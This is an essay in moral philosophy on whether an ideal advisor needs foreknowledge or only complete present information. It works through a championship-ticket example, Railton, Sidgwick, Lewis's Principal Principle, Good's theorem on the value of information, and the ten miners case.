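# Must an Ideal Advisor Know the Future? Foreknowledge, Present Information and Outcomes That Have to Be Played Out

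## Ideal advisors and two ways of knowing a championship result

In moral philosophy, an ideal advisor is an imagined version of a real person who is perfectly rational and fully informed. According to several theories, what is good for someone, or what she ought to do, is whatever this advisor would recommend to her. "Fully informed" could mean, among other things, knowing everything about the world up to the present, or knowing the future as well. Advisors of these two kinds will sometimes give different advice, and philosophers disagree about which kind the theories need.

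Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and homesick and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which is common among tourists and hard to notice in oneself, and milk would unsettle his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and with complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind, circumstances and history and of the laws of nature that bear on them. He knows that clear fluids would help quickly and even ease the homesickness, and he also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking them. Given all this, he would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids. On Railton's account, that is what it means for the fluids, and not the milk, to be good for Lonnie, whatever Lonnie craves. Roughly, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if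 he knew what he were doing".

The theory depends on what the counterpart would want for the ordinary person, not what she would want for herself. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author explain why with the example of a trip to the cinema. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the showing times. Her fully informed counterpart doesn't want to look them up, because she already knows them, but she would still advise the ordinary person to do so.

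Connie Rosati (1995) gave the name "Ideal Advisor" to accounts of a person's good of this kind, which Henry Sidgwick suggested and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Railton developed. In a review of her article, Kurt Norlin (1995) summarizes the idea as translating "What is good for me?" into "What would my fully informed self have me pursue?" Derek Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, distinguishes theories that use such an imagined figure to explain a person's good from those that use it to explain her reasons for action, such as Michael Smith's, or moral obligation, such as Roderick Firth's. On a theory of reasons of this kind, a person has most reason to do something because her omniscient, perfectly rational counterpart would do it or would advise her to do it. Baker takes "omniscient" to include knowledge of every event that will ever occur. Railton is less exact about what the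 counterpart knows, listing the person's constitution, capacities, circumstances and history, followed by "and so on".

### A standard and a guide

Nobody can consult Lonnie-Plus. Loeb (1995) grants that no one reasonably expects to be fully informed, but replies that we can still ask what would move a person who was. This reply works if the theory is a standard (an account of what makes an answer right), but not if it is a guide (a method for reaching the answer).

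The distinction is familiar from debates about utilitarianism. Critics complained that nobody could calculate all the consequences of an act before acting, and Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism illustrates the difference with two examples. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but a golfer need not compute forces while planning a shot. Total return is what makes a stock investment good, but the best way to choose one might be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Rosati likewise holds that ideal advisor accounts supply a standard of our good "even if we cannot employ that standard in making our choices".

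A standard need not be usable, but it has to give a definite answer in every case, because there is nothing further to consult if it doesn't. A guide, by contrast, can be roughly right. The LessWrong post makes this point to contrast ideal advisor theories with a proposal for finding out, accurately enough, what an AI system should help people to get.

The distinction between guides and standards may also be less clear than it looks. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my fully informed self cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. What is rational for me to want depends on how I could come by the desire, so what my fully informed self could reasonably want for me depends on what it could reliably tell me. Communication therefore affects the standard too, although it seemed to matter only for guides.

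Railton adds that it is facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the available drinks, not Lonnie-Plus's preference, that make the clear fluids good for Lonnie. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus has the preference. If that is right, the question of what an ideal advisor must know is partly about an imaginary person's mind and partly about which facts help to make something good for someone, and whether facts about next week are among them.

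### The ticket

Two teams, A and B, meet in a final that cannot end in a draw. Given all the facts up to kick-off, A has a 60 percent chance of winning. A fan can buy a ticket that costs 50 and pays 100 if A wins and nothing if B wins. Suppose that she cares only about the money, values each unit of it equally, and cannot affect the match by buying the ticket.

Her first possible advisor is a present-information advisor, who knows the laws of nature and every fact up to now and reasons perfectly from them, but has no direct access to the future. This advisor finds a 60 percent chance of gaining 50 and a 40 percent chance of losing 50. The expected gain, the average of the results weighted by their chances, is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10, so the advisor recommends buying.

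Her other possible advisor is an oracle. The term comes from Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge*, where it means any source of foreknowledge in a strict sense. A belief counts as foreknowledge only if the future events it is about cause it. Most knowledge of the future is ordinary prediction, such as Gallow's knowledge that it will snow in Toronto next winter. The oracle can report the result of next week's final as an honest spectator can report the result of last week's. It doesn't matter how she does this. She could be a time traveller, or have eyes that detect tachyons (hypothetical faster-than-light particles) instead of photons. If she has seen B win, she tells the fan to keep her money.

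Before anyone hears what the oracle has seen, it is possible to work out what following her is worth.

| Advisor followed | If A wins (60 percent) | If B wins (40 percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-information advisor | buy, gain 50 | buy, lose 50 | 10 |
| Oracle | buy, gain 50 | do not buy, 0 | 30 |

The oracle's advice is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to the fan on average, which is 20 more than the 10 the fan could have had without foreknowledge. The two advisors give the same advice when A wins, so the whole gain comes from the four times in ten that B wins, when the oracle saves the fan 50.

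How much foreknowledge adds depends on how much the present leaves to chance. For this ticket, if A's chance of winning is p and p is at least one half, foreknowledge adds 50 × (1 − p), which is 25 units for an even match and half a unit for a match that A has a 99 percent chance of winning. Lonnie's case is close to the 99 percent match because dehydration runs a predictable course. An advisor who works out what milk would do to him and an advisor who has watched it happen will both recommend water, so his case cannot show which of them Railton's theory requires.

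### Three reasons for not knowing the winner

An ordinary supporter may be unable to name the winner because they lack information. For example, A's goalkeeper has hurt her wrist and told nobody. A supporter who knew this would give A a lower chance. The present-information advisor knows it by definition, so the 60 percent already accounts for the injury.

A person can also have all the data and fail to work out what follows from them. In chess, for example, both players see the whole board and know all the rules, yet good players still lose. A commenter on the LessWrong post remarks that unbounded but finite computing power would be enough for perfect play. The losing player lacked computation. A present-information advisor reasons perfectly and so should not lack it, but the case is more complicated if the match is computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can reach its later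 state in essentially fewer steps than the match itself takes.

Philosophers who believe in an open future hold that some statements about what will happen are not yet true. If "B will win" is such a statement on the eve of the final, an advisor who cannot say whether B will win is not missing any knowledge, and an oracle has nothing to foresee. Gallow sets this possibility aside and assumes that facts about the future are as fixed and determinate as facts about the past. He adds that if time branches, it becomes less clear in what sense anyone could have foreknowledge.

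Which of these reasons applies to the final depends partly on determinism, the thesis that the complete present state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one future. If determinism is true, the facts at kick-off and the laws together imply a winner. An advisor with all those facts and enough computing power could name the winner without looking ahead, and would always agree with the oracle. The 60 percent figure would then describe only the uncertainty of people who know less.

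The example therefore treats the 60 percent as an objective chance, a probability that an event has at a time, whatever anyone believes. In Railton's illustration, someone ideally informed about the laws of physics and the relevant initial conditions would give a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of radioactive decay in a sample of uranium. The physical facts make the probability one fifth and explain her judgement, not the other way round. Further study of the sample as it is now would not change the figure, just as learning more about the players as they walk out would not change A's 60 percent. The example does not address whether real matches are like this, which is a question for physics as much as for philosophy.

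Objective chance does not require an open future, because a result can be a matter of chance even if there is already a fact about what it will be. If there is such a fact, "B will win" was true the night before the final, even though everything that had happened by then gave B only a 40 percent chance. The oracle knows this fact about the future and the present-information advisor does not. If the future is open, there is no such fact yet, and the two advisors know the same things about the final.

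### What would happen, and what one ought to do

An advisor compares options, and the person advised will take at most one of them. The advisor therefore needs counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if something were different. These are easy for the fan deciding whether to buy the ticket, because the purchase doesn't affect the match. They are much harder for A's coach, who wants to know whether to start a different striker. An oracle who has seen A lose has seen A lose with the striker who actually played, and that result doesn't show how the match would have gone with the other one.

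Gallow's statement of causal decision theory, on which people should choose by what their acts would bring about, keeps these two kinds of information apart. The value of an option *a* is

U(*a*) = the sum, over every way *w* that things might be, of C(*w*) × D*ₐ*(*w*).

Here C(*w*) is how confident the chooser is that *w* is how things are, and D*ₐ*(*w*) is how desirable the result of choosing *a* would be if *w* is how things are. The fan who considers buying has confidence 0.6 that A wins, which would give a result of 50, and 0.4 that B wins, which would give −50, so the value of buying is 10, as before. Once the oracle has announced B, the confidences become 0 and 1 and the value of buying drops to −50. The announcement changes C but not D*ₐ*. The coach's difficulty is with D*ₐ*, which causal decision theorists define in different ways. David Lewis, for example, in effect uses the objective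 chances at the time of choice, given the act.

What a person ought to do depends on all the facts in the fact-relative sense of "ought", and on the evidence she has in the evidence-relative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who meets a runaway teenager with no money to get home, buys him a bus ticket and puts him on the bus. A freak accident kills him. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly, since the consequences were terrible, but add that nobody should blame her. Others find that verdict absurd and judge her act by what she could have foreseen, or by what was likely.

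A harm can also be likely without being foreseeable. In the same entry, a boy called Don, who is too ignorant about food to know that rotten meat makes people ill, feeds some to his little sister. He could not have foreseen the harm, but it was objectively likely. The accident that killed Alice's runaway was not objectively likely. An act can therefore be judged by how it in fact turned out, how it was objectively likely to turn out, or how it looked on the agent's own evidence. Philosophers often use "objective consequentialism" for theories based on either actual or objectively probable results, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the actual future counts.

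The present-information advisor judges by objective likelihood. The advisor knows far more than any fan, so the advice is not evidence-relative in the usual sense. It is fact-relative only if "all the facts" means the facts up to the present. If the fan takes the advice and buys, and B then wins, she did what she ought to have done given the chances and her own evidence, but given the result she ought to have kept her 50.

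## The view that the advisor must know the future

Only an advisor who knows that B will win can tell the fan to keep her 50. Some philosophers define the ideal advisor as temporally omniscient, meaning that she knows all past, present and future facts.

### What four philosophers ask the advisor to know

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick starts from Hobbes's remark that people call "good" whatever they desire. But people desire things they know to be bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Sidgwick explains that they foresee the bad effects without feeling them in advance. Things can also disappoint people once they have them. So he ties what is good to what a person would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like.

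That forecast covers only the thing desired. To define what is good for someone on the whole, Sidgwick also has to include the consequences. He first considers what a person would seek if he foreknew, and vividly imagined, all the consequences of seeking it. He thinks this is not enough, because some conduct changes people's desires so that they never regret it. A man may live out his days as a "contented pig" when he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore revises the definition to what the man would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of "all the different lines of conduct open to him". The man can then compare the contented life with the better one before either has changed him.

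Sidgwick calls this definition admissible but prefers another, on which a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and only his own existence were considered. He prefers it because it gives a person's good some authority over his other desires. It still requires just as much knowledge of the future.

In 1952, Roderick Firth described an ideal observer, an imagined being whose reactions to an act determine whether the act is right. According to Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth made the observer omniscient about all non-ethical facts and "omnipercipient", roughly, able to imagine everything as vividly as if perceiving it. Firth accepted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". He left out ethical facts because a theory can't explain rightness by the reactions of someone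 who already knows what is right. The result of next week's final is not an ethical fact, so if there is already a fact about who wins, Firth's observer knows it. Other theories of this type require less knowledge. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, mentions an early version by Thomas Carson that requires full information only about the case at hand, which leaves it unclear whether what happens afterwards counts as part of the case.

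Michael Smith has described his ideal agent in several ways. According to Hills's *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, the fully rational agent of *The Moral Problem* (1994) has no false beliefs and all *relevant* true ones. Baker finds stronger wording in papers that Smith published ten years later, where the agent is "omniscient" and "maximally informed". In two of those papers Smith answers critics of the book, and Baker concludes that he had meant omniscience all along. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), Smith describes an agent with the capacity to know what the world is like, whatever it is like, "to the extent that it is knowable". If nobody can know more than the odds before the final is played, an agent who knows the odds has all the knowledge that Smith requires. But if oracles are possible, the result is knowable too, and the agent would seem to need to know it.

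Railton's list of what Lonnie-Plus knows does not include future events, unless its "and so on" covers them. In another of Railton's definitions, which Loeb quotes, the person contemplates "his present situation". Railton also says in a footnote that what is good for someone at a given time depends on facts that exist at that time. His ideally informed judge of radioactive decay knows the probability of a certain rate of decay, and Railton does not mention whether the judge knows if that rate will occur. These passages suggest a present-information advisor, but one remark suggests an advisor who knows the future. Railton writes that Lonnie-Plus presumably wants no more information for himself, because "there is no more to be had". An advisor waiting to hear the result of the final would want more information, and could have it by the end of the evening. Railton may mean only that there is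 no more to be had yet, but he doesn't say so.

Of the four, only Sidgwick explicitly asks for foresight. Firth is committed to it if there are facts about the future, and whether Smith's latest wording requires it depends on what is knowable. Railton seems not to need it.

### Advice that ends in disaster

The main argument for temporal omniscience is that an advisor who doesn't know the future can give terrible advice. In the earlier example, Alice put a runaway teenager on a bus, and he died in a freak accident. Even an advisor who knew everything up to the moment of departure might have recommended the bus.

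1. On an ideal advisor theory, the best thing to do is whatever the advisor recommends, and there is no further standard to correct her by.
2. If she doesn't know one of the consequences of an option, she may recommend that option even though the consequence is terrible.
3. If she had known about the consequence, she would have recommended something else.
4. So, by her own better-informed judgement, the option she recommended was not the best one.
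5. Her recommendation therefore cannot define what is best unless she knows every consequence.

It makes no difference to the argument how unlikely the accident was, or how well the advisor reasoned from what she knew.

Someone who thinks the best option is the best *bet* will reject the fourth step. On this view the advisor was right to recommend the bus, and she later learned only that the boy had been unlucky. The step assumes that when she judges again, knowing the outcome, she is answering the same question as before and answering it better. This is hard to deny if the question is what was good for the boy, since few people would say that catching that bus was good for him, but much easier to deny if the question is what Alice ought to have done. So the argument is stronger for theories of a person's good, such as Sidgwick's, than for theories of reasons or obligation.

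Baker adds that an advisor who is very confident about the outcome, but not certain, can also go wrong, because a tiny doubt is sometimes enough to make a rational agent hold back. Suppose a venture gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails, and that it will in fact succeed. An advisor who gives it a 99.8 percent chance of success calculates an expected result of 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000 = −1.002 and advises against it, so the person misses the gain. Baker concludes that an ideal agent has to be certain of how things will turn out.

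Baker also thinks that omniscience requires certainty. An omniscient agent must know long combinations of truths as well as single ones, and small doubts add up. If she were 99.9 percent sure of each of 10,000 independent truths, her confidence that all of them held would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, which is less than 1 in 20,000 and too low to count as knowledge.

### All the facts or only the relevant ones

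The advisor would be less godlike if she had only the relevant facts. She could advise the fan about the ticket without knowing how many pebbles are on Brighton beach.

Baker argues in a footnote that an ideal advisor theory of reasons can't limit the advisor's knowledge to the relevant facts, because the theory would then be circular. A fact is relevant to a decision if it bears on what the person has reason to do. But according to the theory, the person has a reason to do something because her ideal counterpart would do it or advise it, and what the counterpart would advise depends on which facts she knows. If the counterpart knows only the relevant facts, we have to understand what a reason is before we can say what she knows, and the theory was supposed to explain what a reason is. Requiring her to know every fact avoids the circle because we can understand "every fact" without the idea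 of a reason.

In his book, Smith took his definition of a relevant fact from Bernard Williams. A fact is relevant if learning it would dispose the agent, given her desires, to act in a certain way. This defines relevance by the agent's psychology, without mentioning reasons. Baker objects that a fact that would move a person as she is now might not move her if she were already convinced of something else, in particular of what she was going to do. If so, we can't sort the relevant facts from the others one at a time, because the relevance of each can depend on what else she knows.

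Even if Smith's answer succeeds, it does not help to exclude facts about the future from what the advisor must know. A fan who learned that B was going to win would be disposed to keep her money, so the result of the match is relevant by this test.

But the circularity argument doesn't show that the advisor must know the future either, because it rules out only limits that depend on relevance. "Every fact up to now" sets a limit by date, which has nothing to do with reasons. Railton's list, which goes by subject, also avoids the circularity. A limit by date does face the complaint that the idealization is ad hoc, which Ben-Moshe counts among the standard challenges to ideal observer theories. If the advisor may know the state of every muscle on the pitch at kick-off, a defender of the limit has to explain why she may not know the score two hours later.

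### What free information is worth

Decision theory gives a more general reason to want a better-informed advisor. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Expected utility is the same kind of weighted average as the fan's expected gain from the ticket.

Suppose that someone must choose an option *a* without knowing which state *s* the world is in. She gives each state a probability P(*s*), and the result of choosing *a* in state *s* has the value *u*(*a*, *s*). If she chooses at once, the best she can expect is

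V₀ = the highest value, over all options *a*, of Σₛ P(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

Now suppose that she can first find out which one of several possible findings *e* is true. Her expectation before she finds out is

V₁ = Σₑ P(*e*) × (the highest value, over all options *a*, of Σₛ P(*s* | *e*) *u*(*a*, *s*)).

Let *a\** be the option she would have chosen at once. She can still choose *a\** after any finding, so her best option then is at least as good as *a\**. If she stuck to *a\** whatever she found, her average would be V₀, because the probabilities P(*s* | *e*), weighted by P(*e*), add up to P(*s*). So V₁ is at least V₀. The two are equal only if *a\** would remain one of her best options whatever she learned.

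The ticket was worth 10 to the fan without foreknowledge and 30 with an oracle. Suppose she instead has a tipster who names the right winner 80 percent of the time, whichever team wins. She buys only if he names A. In 48 percent of cases he names A and A wins, and in 8 percent he names A but B wins, so her average is 0.48 × 50 − 0.08 × 50 = 20. If the tipster is right only 55 percent of the time, she should buy the ticket whichever team he names, so his tips are worth nothing to her.

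Good's theorem applies only if the information is free, in time and effort as well as money. The agent must also revise her probabilities in the standard way, from P(*s*) to P(*s* | *e*), and expect to choose the best option afterwards. Receiving the information must not change the options or the value of their results. This last condition fails for a fan who has recorded a match and wants to watch it in suspense, because hearing the score would make it less enjoyable.

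The theorem also holds only on average. In 12 percent of cases, A wins after the 80 percent tipster has named B, and the fan misses a gain of 50 that she would have had without his tip. True but partial information about the present can mislead her in the same way. An oracle's report of the result can't mislead her, because she then knows who wins. This is a reason to want an advisor who knows the outcome and not just a great deal of evidence about it.

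It is less clear what the theorem shows about ideal advisor theories. It takes the values *u*(*a*, *s*) as given, whereas Sidgwick and Railton use information partly to find out what a person would value if she knew more. It also shows that the fan would be wise to use an oracle as a guide if she could consult it for free, but a philosopher can accept the theorem and still hold that the standard of what she ought to do is the best bet on present facts.

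### The options nobody takes

Most decisions affect the result, like the coach's choice of striker and unlike the fan's purchase. For such decisions, even complete knowledge of what will happen is not enough to give advice. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses of conduct, and a full record of the actual future contains the results of only one.

Sidgwick's definition allows for hypothetical facts, since it covers every line of conduct open to the person. He says the resulting idea of good rests on fact, "actual or hypothetical". Railton's example also depends on hypothetical facts. Lonnie-Plus can see what would happen if Lonnie stayed dehydrated, although Lonnie may well drink some water and recover.

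The advisor therefore has to know what would follow from each option. If she knows the actual future, she knows this for the option that the person will take. She can compare the options without knowing which one the person will take, and Baker argues that an agent who knew what she herself would do could not rationally deliberate about it.

It is not obvious how the oracle could know what would have happened under the options not taken. In a case like Lonnie's she can work it out from the present, but so can a present-information advisor. Her special advantage is that she can see results that depend on chance, but she sees only those that come about. To advise the coach about the striker he leaves out, she would have to know how a match that nobody plays would have gone. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about how it would have gone when the result would have been a matter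 of chance. The tachyon-detecting eyes from the earlier example would not help, because a match that never takes place emits no tachyons for them to detect.

Defenders of temporal omniscience therefore need to count facts about what would have happened among "all the facts", as Sidgwick in effect does.

### Predicting an advisor nobody can meet

Several philosophers object that a being with so much knowledge is no use as a moral standard because nobody can tell what she would say. Linda Zagzebski points out that it is hard to imagine being omniscient, and harder to imagine how one would then react. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, explaining why Hume did not rely on such an observer, says that her verdicts would depend on the actual, long-term effects of each person's character on everyone affected, and that we can't begin to anticipate them.

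Kawall replies that utilitarians and Kantians have trouble with complex cases too, and that ideal observer theorists are describing a standard and not a method of deciding. Kawall also argues that people can often predict the observer's verdict without sharing her point of view, just as we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. We don't need to be certain of our prediction, because most theorists of knowledge no longer think that knowledge requires certainty. A person who knows the facts of an ordinary case and watches out for her own biases will usually judge as the observer would. She can also explain her judgement, for example by pointing out that a case involves torture, which would repel the observer as it repels us.

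She can also learn from admirable people. Kawall's example is Dorothy Day, who founded a house for homeless people in New York in 1933 and knew a great deal about poverty. Nothing suggests that Day considered the movements of distant comets when deciding what to do. Kawall infers that a virtuous observer who knew all about comets would ignore them too. If so, much of what an omniscient being knows doesn't affect its verdicts, and our ignorance of it does no harm.

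Kawall accepts that unforeseeable consequences can be crucial and that they will sometimes prevent us from knowing the observer's verdict. He says this is a limitation of human beings, not a flaw in the theory, and that there is no reason to think such cases are typical.

How typical they are depends partly on how much chance there is in the world. The oracle says to buy the ticket if A is going to win and not to buy it if B is. A fan who knew every fact up to kick-off could do no better than predict that the oracle will say "buy", and she would be right 60 percent of the time. For an even match she would be right half the time. Neither better character nor the example of Dorothy Day would improve her accuracy. Kawall's reply therefore works well for cases like Lonnie's, where present facts make the important results nearly certain, and badly for cases in which chance decides them.

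The long-term effects that Sayre-McCord raises are also a problem for Kawall's reply, because every act has such effects. If they all count, the reply works only if they leave the verdict unchanged in most cases, and the example of comets does not show that they do. A comet does not affect whether one should shelter someone, but what that person does over the next forty years might. Ben-Moshe is also sceptical about some of Kawall's solutions, but gives no argument.

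On Sayre-McCord's reading, Hume instead judges a person's character only by how it *tends* to affect the people around her, so nobody has to trace its actual effects. Kawall objects that this point of view is hardly easier to reach, because we would still have to know people's real motives, and the people around a politician may include a whole nation. This is a fair answer to the claim that Hume's standard is easy to apply. But for foreknowledge, it matters more that a character has its tendencies now, while some of its actual effects may be decades away.

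Kawall also worries that people will feel unfairly judged by a standard they can't see, and he responds by distinguishing right acts from justified ones. An act is justified if it is appropriate given what the agent, through no fault of her own, doesn't know. A man who tries to poison a village by putting fluoride in its water, and happens to add the ideal amount for people's teeth, does the right thing but is not justified and deserves no praise. Alice's act is justified but not right. An omniscient observer could know that the bus journey would kill the boy and still approve of her act as justified.

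Smith's account of the ideal agent allows something similar. The ideal agent has a plan for every contingency, including one in which she knows less than she actually does, and ordinary people have reason to carry out their ideal counterpart's plan for someone in their circumstances. The fan's circumstances presumably include not knowing who will win. If so, her counterpart's plan for her could be to buy the ticket, even though the counterpart knows that B will win.

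## The view that complete present information is enough

On a rival view, an ideal advisor needs only to know the facts available now and reason from them without error. She tells the fan to buy the ticket, and her advice is not wrong even though B wins the next day.

Richard Brandt set a limit of this kind in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive a process in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant available information. By available information he meant the accepted science of the person's own day, what publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Someone with this information could estimate the odds on the final but could not know the result. The definition also excludes many facts about the present, such as a goalkeeper's secret injury or a danger in someone's diet that chemists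 will discover only in a century. Brandt's test therefore requires far less knowledge than a present-information advisor has.

John Rawls distinguished two standards in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person's plan of life is subjectively rational if she has done the best she could with the information she had. It is objectively rational if she would choose it with accurate and complete information, and only this plan determines her real good. Rawls drew on Sidgwick here. If "complete" information includes what will come of each plan, the objective standard requires foreknowledge wherever chance affects the results. A present-information advisor would use a standard between these two, taking account of every fact up to today, including those the person doesn't know, and treating later events as matters of chance.

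### Matching belief to chance

A defender of this view has to explain why "60 percent" is a good enough answer about the final. Much of the explanation comes from David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), which connects objective chance with credence, the degree to which someone believes something.

Someone who is certain that a coin is fair should have a credence of 50 percent that it will land heads. Suppose she also learns that its weight is off-centre and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. She might be unreasonable to remain certain that the chance is 50 percent, but if she does, Lewis argues, her credence in heads should stay at 50 percent too, because past tosses are evidence about the next one only by being evidence about its chance. If she is unsure of the chance, she should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it.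 In Lewis's example, she has a credence of 27 percent that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent that it is 80 percent, so her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62 percent.

Lewis calls the general rule the Principal Principle:

C(*Q* | *X* and *E*) = *x*.

Here *Q* is a statement about what happens, *X* is the statement that the chance of *Q* at a certain time is *x*, and *E* is the person's other evidence. *C* stands for credences a reasonable person could have before having any evidence. A fan who is certain that A has a 60 percent chance of winning should therefore be 60 percent confident that A will win, however much she has read about earlier matches.

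The rule holds only if *E* is admissible, meaning that it bears on the outcome only through the chance. Lewis does not define admissibility, but he counts facts about history up to the time in question, and facts about how chances depend on history, as generally admissible. The testimony of someone who saw the coin land is inadmissible. A person who hears in the afternoon that the noon toss came up heads should be almost certain that it did, although its chance just before noon was 50 percent. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a reliable crystal ball that shows heads before the toss. Its owner's credence in heads should be near 1, not 0.5. The principle needs some such exception to be consistent because, as Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, if *E* includes the denial of *Q*, the probability of *Q* is 0 whatever its chance.

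This principle partly supports the view that complete present information is enough. Without information from the future, nobody can do better than to match their confidence to the chances, which an advisor with complete present information knows. But anyone who has information from the future should stop relying on the chances, so the principle also gives a reason to listen to an oracle, if there is one.

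Lewis restates the principle in a form that describes the present-information advisor almost exactly:

P*ₜ*(*Q*) = C(*Q* | *Hₜ* and *T*).

The chance of *Q* at time *t* is the credence any reasonable person would have in *Q* if she knew *Hₜ*, the complete history of the world up to *t*, and *T*, the complete theory of how chances depend on history. Two reasonable advisors who know both must agree about the odds, even if they began with different credences. This matters because a standard has to give a definite answer. Lewis wonders whether history alone would be enough for agreement. He finds it hard to believe that reason allows people so little leeway, but he leaves the question open. The present-information advisor knows the laws as well as the history, so the answer doesn't affect her.

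### Why stop at the present?

Lewis's account of chance also suggests an answer to the complaint that limiting the advisor's information by date is ad hoc. He pictures time as a tree whose trunk is the past and whose branches are the futures that still have some chance of coming about. Once something has happened, there is no longer any chance that it went otherwise. At kick-off, the condition of the players' muscles is settled in this way but the score is not, so the limit follows a division in the world and not just one in the theory.

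That answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that a person's good depends only on the trunk. The bus journey was bad for Alice's runaway, even though the branch on which he died had almost no chance of occurring.

The limit also makes advice depend on when it is given. In another of Lewis's examples, someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00, chooses her turns by tossing a coin, and hopes to reach the centre by noon. Her chance of success is 42 percent when she enters. By 11:30 she has strayed and it is down to 26 percent, by 11:45 it is up to 78 percent, and at 11:49 she arrives. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays 100 if she succeeds, and a bystander keeps offering her 50 for it. A present-information advisor would tell her to sell at 11:00 and 11:30 and to keep the ticket at 11:45. An oracle would tell her to keep it throughout. The present-information advisor's recommendations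 don't contradict each other, because each concerns a choice at a particular moment, but the advisor can't say what was best for the ticket-holder without specifying a time.

Real oracles would raise a stranger difficulty. Lewis notes that the past might contain seers who foresaw the results of chance events, or time travellers who witnessed them. Suppose an oracle saw B win and now remembers it. Her memory is a fact about the present, so an advisor who knows every fact up to now knows what the oracle remembers. If the advisor also knows how the oracle came by the memory, she can infer the winner, and the two advisors then agree.

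Lewis sets such cases aside and treats all historical information as admissible. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* proposes a more exact test. Information overrides the chances only if nobody could derive it from the laws of nature, a standard statistical assumption about how the universe began, and the events in their own past light cone (those from which light could already have reached them). A defender of the present-information advisor could borrow this test, letting the advisor use whatever follows from the past by the ordinary laws and counting anything beyond that as foreknowledge, even if it is stored in somebody's memory.

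### Knowing more and reasoning better

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for treating someone as an expert. A database-expert has more information than other people, while an analyst-expert is better at judging how strongly one fact supports another.

The club doctor who examined the goalkeeper's wrist is a database-expert on the final. A statistician who has read only what the fan has read, but is better at judging how much an injured goalkeeper matters, is an analyst-expert. A present-information advisor is both, since she has a complete record of the world up to kick-off and perfect judgement about what it supports. The oracle need not be an analyst, since she could know nothing about football and still have seen B lift the trophy.

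The fan should consult these experts differently. If a database-expert knows everything that the fan knows and more, and reasons at least as well, the fan can simply adopt her opinion. She has to show an analyst her own evidence and ask how likely A's victory is, given that evidence. Hall regards chance as an analyst-expert. On this account, credence in *Q* should match not the plain chance of *Q* but the chance of *Q* given the evidence:

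C(*Q* | *E*, and the chance of *Q* given *E* is *x*) = *x*.

This version needs no exception for inadmissible evidence. Suppose the fan's 80 percent tipster is really an imperfect oracle, and he names B. He names B wrongly in 12 percent of all cases and rightly in 32 percent, so the chance that A wins, given his report, is 12 ÷ (12 + 32), or about 27 percent. If he were infallible, it would be 0. At 27 percent, the ticket is worth about −23 on average, so the fan should not buy it.

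On this view, knowledge of the future is just more information. An advisor with complete information about only the present would weigh that knowledge perfectly if someone gave it to her, so lacking it is not a flaw in her reasoning. The dispute is therefore only about the "fully informed" part of the ideal, not the "perfectly rational" part. Defenders of foreknowledge will reply that an advisor who lacks this knowledge is not fully informed.

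### Ten miners

The best-known argument against letting an omniscient advisor decide what people ought to do uses a case that Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either the north or the south shaft of a mine, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, everyone survives. If they block the other, all the water flows into the miners' shaft and everyone drowns. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the miner lowest down drowns. In Michael Shaffer's version, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

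| Action | Saved if miners are in north shaft | Saved if miners are in south shaft | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block north shaft | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block south shaft | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, and think most moral theories would imply this. If saving lives is all that counts, blocking a shaft is better than blocking neither only when the rescuers are more than 90 percent sure that the miners are in it. But an advisor who knew where the miners were would always recommend blocking that shaft instead.

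This is awkward for objectivists, who think that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, known and unknown. G. E. Moore defended objectivism by pointing out that we can be justified in saying that we ought to do something if it is *probably* the best option. That doesn't help the rescuers, who know for certain that blocking neither is not the best option. Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt Moore's reply in easier cases too. A driver at a blind country junction can be almost sure that no car is coming. Speeding through is then probably best in light of all the facts, but she still ought to slow down. They quote Allan Gibbard's explanation that an "ought" based on all the facts only ranks the options from best to worst, whereas a choice under risk also depends on how much better or worse they are. If the danger were a mud puddle instead of a collision, the driver could reasonably speed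 through at the same odds.

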